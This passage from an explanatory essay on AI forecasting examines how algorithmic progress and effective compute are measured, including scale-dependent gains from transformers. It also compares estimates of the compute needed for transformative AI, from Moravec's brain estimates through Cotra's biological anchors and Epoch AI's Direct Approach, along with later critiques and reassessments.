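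Measuring algorithmic progress by the model that needs the least training compute to reach a given level of performance can produce absurd results when few models are available. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about equally well, but GPT-5 came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. The difference arose because the two companies had different methods at the same time, not because anyone invented a fivefold improvement during that month.

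Ho is more persuaded by a comparison of two models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to calculate that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it supports his more cautious conclusion that the yearly reduction is "several times" and that no particular number deserves much confidence.

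### Selection, data and post-training

The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this assumption can distort the result. Developers know something about their own methods before they decide how large a model to train, so how much compute and data they use may depend on how good those methods are.

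The distortion is easiest to follow for data alone. The statistical model estimates how fast loss falls as the dataset grows, and how fast it falls each year when the dataset stays the same size. The second rate divided by the first is the rate of algorithmic progress, because it expresses a year's improvement as an equivalent increase in data. If a developer with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest dataset while its rivals use more data to make up for worse methods, large datasets will tend to go with poor methods. The model will then underestimate how much data helps, and so overestimate the rate of progress. The bias is reversed if the developers with the best methods also have the most data.

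Whitfill compared the 2024 study's estimate of the benefit of data with results from experiments that kept the methods fixed. The exponent y, which measures this benefit, was about 0.04 in the study and about 0.37 in the experiments. On a simple reading, the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine, and required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill stresses that this is a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data.

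He also simulated the bias, using the real dataset sizes and dates but an invented rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The statistical model estimated only 16.5 per cent when the correlation between better methods and larger datasets was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, accepts that the objection could be serious. A correction by the full factor of nine is hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, but the simulation shows that the study's narrow interval reflected only part of the uncertainty.

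Another difficulty is that much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The calculations can't separate the two, because a model that learns from cleaner text also needs less compute. Ho suspects that data account for most of the progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If the compute needed had fallen tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to text that other models wrote for training.

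Training on data generated by other models makes compute-equivalent gains harder to interpret. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Distillation helps a developer catch up with an existing model using little compute, but it doesn't let the owner of the best model train a better one with the same compute. Forecasts of when a new ability will first appear depend on progress at the frontier, so rates based on distilled models are likely to be too high for them.

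*Post-training* is another gap in the figures. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers. They publish little about how much compute this takes, so researchers cannot estimate a trend. Ho's survey lists gains of five- to thirtyfold for individual techniques and about tenfold for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's safety policy gives a rate of threefold a year, described as an informal estimate, with no derivation. Reasoning models also use much more compute at inference, so part of their apparent saving in training compute is instead used there.

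### Chess programs and the machines they run on

Researchers were trying to separate the effects of better methods from those of better hardware long before language models. As Hernandez and Brown recount, Grace (2013) compared the two in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In most of these fields, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Grace advised readers to treat the figures as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

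For chess, she used published results to estimate how many rating points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed. She credited hardware with the points that Moore's law would explain and software with the rest. This split has the same weakness as the statistical estimates for language models, because if programmers write a new engine to take advantage of a fast computer, some of its strength can't be credited to either the program or the machine alone.

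Running old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones, would show how large that joint part is. In a hypothetical example, an old chess program is rated 2,000 on an old computer and 2,300 on a new one, while a new program is rated 2,400 on the old computer. If the hardware and software gains were independent, the new program would be rated 2,700 on the new computer. If it is rated 2,900 instead, the extra 200 points exist only because both improved. The measured gain from software would then be 400 points on the old computer and 600 on the new one.

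Tests on a single machine can't show whether the gain from better algorithms depends on the computer's speed. Robert Bixby, the head of a company that sells optimisation software, compared 21 years of commercial programs on 1,892 practical problems, using the same hardware throughout. The programs became twice as fast every 13 months, or nearly 700,000 times as fast in all, compared with about 1,500 times for hardware under Moore's law. Bixby had a commercial interest in a large number, but the time limit on each problem lowered the measured gain by making the oldest programs look better than they were. The same programs might have shown a smaller or larger improvement on a much slower computer.

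### Taking language models apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all current language models use this design.

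Most changes saved little compute. A newer activation function improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer positional encoding by 1.44. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent. The largest gains came from applying normalization earlier in each layer (1.87) and from a better optimizer (1.67).

The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the individual gains. The researchers built a transformer with several of the old parts at once and compared it with the modern version. Multiplying the individual gains gave 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. They then compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017, which processes text one step at a time. The product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers suggest that an old part works worse in a modern model than in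 the kind of model it was designed for, so each ablation exaggerates the value of the newer part. A forecaster who combines the gains claimed in separate papers will overestimate the total for the same reason.

Some improvements are hard to test in small models, so the researchers took estimates from the literature. Better data might contribute a factor of about three, better ways of splitting text into units about 1.6, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only some of their parameters for each word, about two. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a gain of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

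Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar gap from an earlier project at the University of Chicago. Three common improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain on a model with 165 million parameters, whereas the literature suggested a gain of ten- to fiftyfold for the transformer at large scale. His team concluded that the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute to be effective. However, the team tested only one model size and relied on published work to decide which improvements depended on scale.

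### How a gain can grow with scale

A difference between two scaling laws is enough to make a gain grow. Let the avoidable part of a model's error fall as a × C^(−α) with the old method and as b × C^(−β) with the new one. If a developer spends C on the new method, the old method needs some larger amount C′ to reach the same error:

a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α). The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C:

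**gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)**

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the constant (a/b)^(1/α), as the definition of effective compute requires. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is called *scale-dependent*. For example, at β/α = 1.2, a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and a millionfold rise multiplies it by about 16.

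Gundlach and colleagues looked for such a difference by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters and the largest had between 20 and 29 million. They tuned both designs in the same way and subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable error. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, a ratio of about 1.4. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a relatively high level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which required more compute for both designs. This is the crossed test that the chess comparison calls for, and it showed that the value of the new method depended on how much compute it had.

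The transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one. The many small changes since 2017 therefore seem to shift the curve without making it much steeper. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on the slope.

The researchers identified one more scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded from their Chinchilla experiments that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice. The two recipes are about equally good within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the newer one's advantage grows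 beyond it. According to the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. This gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

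| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. The researchers suggest that better data, improvements they didn't test or an error in their exponents could explain the difference.

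The 88 per cent figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest experimental runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated from model size and the amount of data, and the researchers extended the curves to a budget five orders of magnitude larger. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper put the total gain above 20,000 at a somewhat larger budget. The share is more robust than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant the researchers tried.

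The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because engineers spent years learning how to scale transformers and had little reason to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes could make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. But a shorter extrapolation agrees reasonably well with other work. At 2017 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from LSTMs to transformers at 77, compared with about 60 in the 2024 study.

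Later evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated scale dependence. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One puts the gain at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. Other improvements may fade as compute grows. According to another study it cites, filtering the training data helps small models but becomes harmful with enough compute. No one has published a curve relating the gain from training reasoning models to compute, but Forethought thinks this gain probably depends on scale, because developers can reward a model for solving a problem only if it sometimes succeeds.

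The small-scale runs are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The share of the historical gain that came from this growth is still a rough estimate, and larger experiments could overturn it.

### A rate that depends on the starting point

If a gain grows with compute, it also grows over time whenever developers increase their compute, even if no one invents anything. When compute rises by a factor of g each year, the formula above implies that the gain rises by

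g^(β/α − 1)

With β/α = 1.2 and fivefold annual growth in compute, this is about 1.38. A researcher who compared each year's models with the old method would report algorithmic progress of 38 per cent a year, even though developers had used the same new method throughout. If compute stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress relative to those is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with current methods shows how much developers have improved on what they already use.

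This can lead to double counting in the date formula, which divides the distance to the required compute by the yearly growth of effective compute. Forecasters usually state the requirement as the FLOP needed with today's methods, which already include the transformer, so the growth rate should include only improvements on those methods. Historical rates measured against older methods include the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, and a forecaster who uses them counts that advantage twice.

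The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the usual product with an extreme alternative. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as whatever growth in compute leaves unexplained, much as economists calculate productivity. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

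where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. If developers stop increasing compute, capability can rise to T² and no further, however good the algorithms become. The appendix says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown the usual model to be wrong "conclusively". That is fair for the change from LSTMs to transformers in small models, but the evidence doesn't show that future improvements will have so strict a limit.

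The difference matters most when growth in compute slows down. A forecast might assume that six orders of magnitude of effective compute remain, that training compute grows fivefold a year, and that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year. Effective compute then grows by about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the threshold in about five years. If spending levels off, training compute grows only 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate of improvement in price-performance. The wait then becomes about nine years if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, or almost 21 if their contribution shrinks in proportion to the growth of compute.

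The truth probably lies between these two cases. Some improvements work at any scale, and Ho points out that in the year before his survey, models improved without much growth in training compute. He attributes this to better data rather than scale-dependent methods. Forethought adds that larger budgets may let researchers find improvements whose benefits were too small to notice in smaller experiments. Past rates would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. The same uncertainty affects arguments that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, since new methods might yield little without more compute.

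Critics of Cotra's 2020 report argue that she underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress and so placed her central date more than a decade too late. Using a higher rate would not be enough to fix the forecast, because the higher estimates mostly describe how quickly other developers catch up with existing models. Forecasters need to know how quickly the best developers improve on their own current methods and how much of that progress would continue if growth in compute slowed, but no published estimate yet provides both.

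## Estimating how much computation a capability needs

To turn growth in effective compute into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute the capability requires. Nobody can measure this before some system has the capability, so forecasters estimate it by comparison. The earliest forecasters compared computers with the human brain. Later ones extrapolated the fall in models' prediction error, or used the progress between earlier models to gauge future ones. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

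### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

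10⁶ points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had put the figure at 10¹³.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he counted the match as support for his estimate. The support is weak, because he had no independent reason to expect a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth.

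Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper bound, because many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work, and used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower figure. According to the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ because he expected engineers to need to simulate individual neurons.

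| Forecaster | Operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ | The best supercomputer between 2004 and 2008 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | The best supercomputer between 2015 and 2024 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | Human-level machines in 2029 |

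These were good forecasts of hardware. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Moravec's $1,000 computer also looks roughly on schedule. The hardware of xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $35,000 per chip in 2025, and such a chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁴ in about 2028. The comparison is loose, since an AI chip's operations are simpler and less exact than the general instructions Moravec had in mind.

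But a computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and these estimates leave out the work of finding one. Bostrom discussed software separately and hoped that neuroscience would supply much of it. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he conceded that the time needed to solve the software problem is harder to analyse rigorously. Machine learning has since made finding a program largely a matter of computation. The roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would run a computer at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed for about 160,000 years. Forecasters therefore needed to estimate the total computation required for training as well as the speed of the finished system.

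### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She considered six answers, which she called biological anchors, and each ties the amount to something in biology.

The simplest anchor, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training a model takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 32 years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment. That was only ten times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. The evolution anchor is the highest, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons because it assumes that developers must repeat the search that produced the human brain.

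Three further anchors assume that developers train an ordinary neural network that runs on about as much computation as the brain. Cotra calculated the training compute as

training compute = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time in which it does what a person does in one second. She set F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she judged 2020 model designs to be less efficient. She estimated P, the number of parameters, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in large networks, which is close to the number of connections in the brain. K and α come from scaling laws, and the term in brackets is the number of training examples a model of that size needs.

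H, the *effective horizon length*, is how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word of a text, feedback is available almost at once, but when it learns to manage a company, it might take months to find out whether a decision paid off. Training computation is proportional to H. With 10¹⁵ examples of one second each, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If each example lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, it takes 10³⁸ FLOP.

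These are about the lowest and highest median values that Cotra gave for the three neural-network anchors, which differ only in horizon length (short, medium or long). She was most uncertain about the horizon length, H, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. In favour of short horizons, she gave the example of customer-service calls. Learning to produce sensible English is probably a significant part of the work, and the right reply often depends on what the customer has just said rather than on how the call will end. In favour of long horizons, she suggested that a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years.

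The genome anchor, at about 10³³ FLOP, also assumes long horizons but a much smaller model, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, it differs from the evolution anchor in assuming that developers can search directly over brain designs instead of simulating the brain's whole evolutionary history.

Cotra combined the six anchors into one probability distribution. CeSIA reports that the neural-network anchors received 65 per cent of the weight, including 30 per cent for the medium-horizon anchor. The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors received 25 per cent, and Cotra reserved the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are too low. She also reduced the probability of the lowest values, because developers had already trained models with nearly that much computation and none had been transformative. Her median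 requirement was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Her central assumptions were that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that the computation needed for a fixed ability would halve every two to three years. She expected the cost of the largest training run to reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double about every two years until it approached 1 per cent of US output. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

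The weights matter more than the precision of the individual anchors. Cotra could not have determined by experiment whether the medium horizon deserved 30 per cent or 60, and she presented her numbers as judgements that readers could replace with their own. Critics have singled out the evolution anchor because more than 90 per cent of its computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little obvious connection with the origin of human intelligence. Defenders answer that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the median. That is true, but removing them does change the width of the distribution, and therefore the probability of a very early or very late date.

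### An upper bound from scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI published the *Direct Approach*, a forecast that doesn't rely on biology. It is based on a hypothetical judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. If the judge can't tell even after reading an entire scientific paper, the model can presumably write such papers, and Epoch AI considers that ability a strong candidate for being transformative.

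Scaling laws connect this test to computation. The avoidable part of a model's prediction error makes its text differ slightly from human text, so each token (a word or part of a word) gives the judge a little evidence. As the avoidable error shrinks, the judge has to read more to reach a verdict.

Epoch AI puts the length of text that should leave the judge undecided at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a central value of about 21,000. It assumes that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical reader to decide. At the central value, the model must therefore be good enough that an ideal reader would need about 400 tokens.

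A rough calculation shows how much computation that implies. If the ideal reader wants odds of ten to one before deciding, the avoidable error must be about ln(10)/400, or 0.006 per token. Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla scaling law, for N parameters and D training tokens:

avoidable error = 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

With the most efficient split of computation between N and D, reaching 0.006 takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. This is at least ten orders of magnitude more than the training runs used to fit the law, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. Raising the second exponent from 0.28 to 0.33, which Epoch AI treats as a change of one standard deviation, lowers the requirement by almost three orders of magnitude.

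Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less computation than imitating human text until nobody can tell the difference. It turns the bound into a central estimate by moving every value in the distribution two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 10³¹·⁴. It also gives less probability to requirements that the largest training run of 2023 had already met.

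With Epoch AI's growth assumptions, the model gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2029 and 90 per cent by 2084. Epoch AI cautions that these dates are not its overall view. Researchers can test some parts of the approach, which is an advantage over the biological anchors. For example, they could measure how much text people need to recognise a model's writing. But several inputs, including the length of text and the handicap of human judges, came from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The approach also assumes that a model which writes convincing papers can do the research behind them, and scaling laws provide no evidence for this.

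### Comparing future models with past ones

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series estimates how much computation a capability needs by comparing models. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which he compares to a preschool child, and GPT-4 (2023), which he compares to a clever secondary-school pupil. He projects that computing power and better algorithms will each add about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of three to six more by the end of 2027. He therefore expects a second jump of similar size, which could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher. He expects further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", changes such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think.

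This method is attractive because it uses the observed behaviour of AI systems. Its yearly total of one order of magnitude is also close to what others have measured. Its weakness is the claim that an equal jump in effective compute will bring an equal improvement in ability. Scaling laws don't establish this, because they predict error, and the same reduction in error may bring much more useful ability at some points than at others.

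The comparison with school ages is another difficulty, because nobody has shown that the gap between a preschooler and a pupil equals the gap between a pupil and a researcher. Children also acquire abilities in a different order from language models, which could recite facts about law and medicine before they could reliably count letters. A forecaster who chose other landmarks could draw a different curve through the same models. Researchers who work with effective compute are also unsure how to interpret it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* carries a warning that it is more speculative and confusing than usual.

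GPT-5 made orders of magnitude even harder to count. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as their predecessor, whereas GPT-5 seems to have used only a few times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from training on reasoning problems and from extra computation at inference. Forecasters can count these gains as better algorithms to keep the total correct, but then they can no longer use GPT-5 to check whether equal jumps in the total bring equal improvements.

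### How fast growth narrows the range of dates

The methods disagree widely about required compute, yet recent forecasts often differ by only a few years. The main reason is faster growth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude. If it only doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would grow by 0.15. For two forecasters whose requirements are a millionfold apart, or six orders of magnitude, the gap between their dates is

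6 / 0.15 = 40 years at the slow rate

6 / 1.03 = 5.8 years at the fast rate

The dates for reaching Cotra's anchors depend on the growth rate in the same way. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor at three growth rates, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At the middle rate, 2.3-fold a year, it would reach Cotra's median requirement in 2053.

| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 methods | Doubling every two years | 2.3-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
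|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2027 | 2023 | 2021 |
| Neural network, lowest median | 10³¹ | 2073 | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2086 | 2048 | 2030 |
| Neural network, highest median | 10³⁸ | 2120 | 2061 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2140 | 2070 | 2037 |

At the slow rate, the horizon length determines whether a transformative model arrives in this century or the next, while at the fast rate it changes the arrival date by seven years. The range of dates is narrower at the fast rate because developers pass through the whole range of computation sooner, but the probability attached to each amount of computation is the same. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates may therefore know very little about how much computation the capability requires.

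The narrow range also depends on growth staying fast until developers reach the far end of it. Suppose one forecaster puts the requirement one order of magnitude above today's effective compute and another puts it seven orders above. With steady 10.7-fold annual growth, their dates are just under six years apart. If annual growth falls to 2.5-fold after four years because developers can no longer multiply their budgets, the first date doesn't change, but the second becomes more than four years later, which widens the gap to about ten years.

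This helps to explain why the Direct Approach's median is four years after its tenth percentile, while its ninetieth percentile is 55 years after the median. The early dates come from computation requirements that developers can meet while spending is still rising quickly. Requirements that are still unmet when budgets level off take much longer to meet, and some are not met by the end of the century.

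### Does required compute depend on what designers know?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published an essay arguing that forecasts of this kind never work. His main objection is that the computation needed for an ability depends on how much designers understand, so no biological quantity can determine it. The brain's computation is the amount needed to run one particular design, and evolution's is the amount used to find that design by blind search. Designers may need far less if they know more than evolution did, or fail with any amount if they know too little. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer from this how much electricity an equally capable machine must use.

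One example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. If better methods halve the required compute every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, the methods of 2006 were three or four halvings behind AlphaGo's. Researchers in 2006 should therefore have been able to match AlphaGo with eight to 16 times its computing power. But Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute excerpted on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, that Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only beginning to publish a workable way to train networks with many layers in 2006, and 16 times the computation would not have made up for what the field had yet to learn.

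Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique addresses assumptions Cotra explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. Her central anchors, for instance, estimate the computation needed to train a network of roughly the brain's size with known methods, which doesn't require anyone to copy the brain. Cotra had also distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and she assigned some probability to all the anchors being too low.

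These replies show that the framework can accommodate Yudkowsky's point, but not that Cotra's estimates accounted for it correctly. If a missing idea makes the requirement astronomically large, the forecast should put more probability on requirements that scaling can't meet, but the brain can't be used to estimate how much more. The AlphaGo example shows that a steady halving time can match the average progress over a period but badly misestimate what was possible at its start.

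Other defenders argue that computation should be central to a forecast because it has changed the most. Over the history of AI, available computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Many new methods were also adaptations to more powerful machines and would have been little use earlier. On this view, researchers usually find suitable methods soon after the computing power for them arrives, so the amount of computation a capability needs is more predictable than Yudkowsky thinks.

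Chess provides some evidence for both sides. Michael Hippke tested old and new chess programs on different amounts of computation. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while hardware has improved by far more than a factor of a thousand since then. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard of play, but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old program could hardly reach it on any machine. A forecast of transformative AI resembles the second case, since it concerns a level that no existing system has reached, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest in that case.

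Biology may still help set an upper limit. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who understand something about intelligence should not need more computation than evolution used. This is a sound reason to doubt extremely large requirements, but the usual estimate of evolution's computation, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is not a strict limit because it covers only animals' nervous systems and not their environment. Developers repeating evolution would also have to simulate an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, which might take more computation than simulating the brains.

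The two sides also disagree about Moravec's record. Yudkowsky presented him as an early example of the failed method, since supercomputers passed his threshold for the brain around 2008 and human-level AI did not follow. Defenders reply that this misreads him. Moravec wrote in 1998 that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitating one person, and that AI research would have to wait for cheaper computers. On this reading, sufficient hardware is a precondition for the research, and the relevant date in his forecast is the 2020s. Defenders add that the present AI boom, which depends heavily on computation, began at roughly the level of computing power he had indicated.

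Moravec's 1988 book makes the case less clear, because it contains a section titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which some readers take as a forecast of human-level machines by 2028 and others as a forecast of the hardware alone. His defenders are right that he did not promise human-level AI for 2008, and his forecast of cheap hardware has held up well. But that success mostly supports his extrapolation of prices, and much less his estimate of the brain's computation, which he scaled up from the retina. An estimate ten times higher or lower would have been just as compatible with the boom that followed.

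### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Enough time has passed to check Cotra's assumptions about growth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits her with expecting that scaling up computation would drive progress when many people doubted it. He also judges her close on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year. He compares this with 200 per cent, a threefold improvement each year, although published measurements of this rate disagree widely.

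Alexander quotes a passage from Cotra's report that shows how the error arose. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's comparison of later designs with AlexNet, which puts the yearly improvement at a factor of about 1.7. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on an ability that no system has yet shown. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30 per cent of the gap between her rate and a threefold yearly improvement. The rest comes from Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Alexander suggests that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, and that progress at the frontier was faster.

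His comparison is rather generous to Cotra's forecast of spending, because he lists the length of training runs, which she left out, as a separate factor. Longer runs cost more, so he counts part of the growth in cost that she failed to predict under run length instead of spending.

The error in the growth rate is large enough to explain most of the difference between Cotra's date and current ones. Her median requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach it in less than 12 years, around 2032 instead of the early 2050s. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. Her original date looks late by comparison, but it is still in the future, and current forecasts could be wrong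 too.

Alexander's growth figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox on Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's framework to include AI that speeds up research. Crox found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. When he reran the model with only the growth rate changed, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034.

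Crox's second change was to lower the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, and he kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more compute. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, but Crox allowed for slower growth in some scenarios and settled on around 2030.

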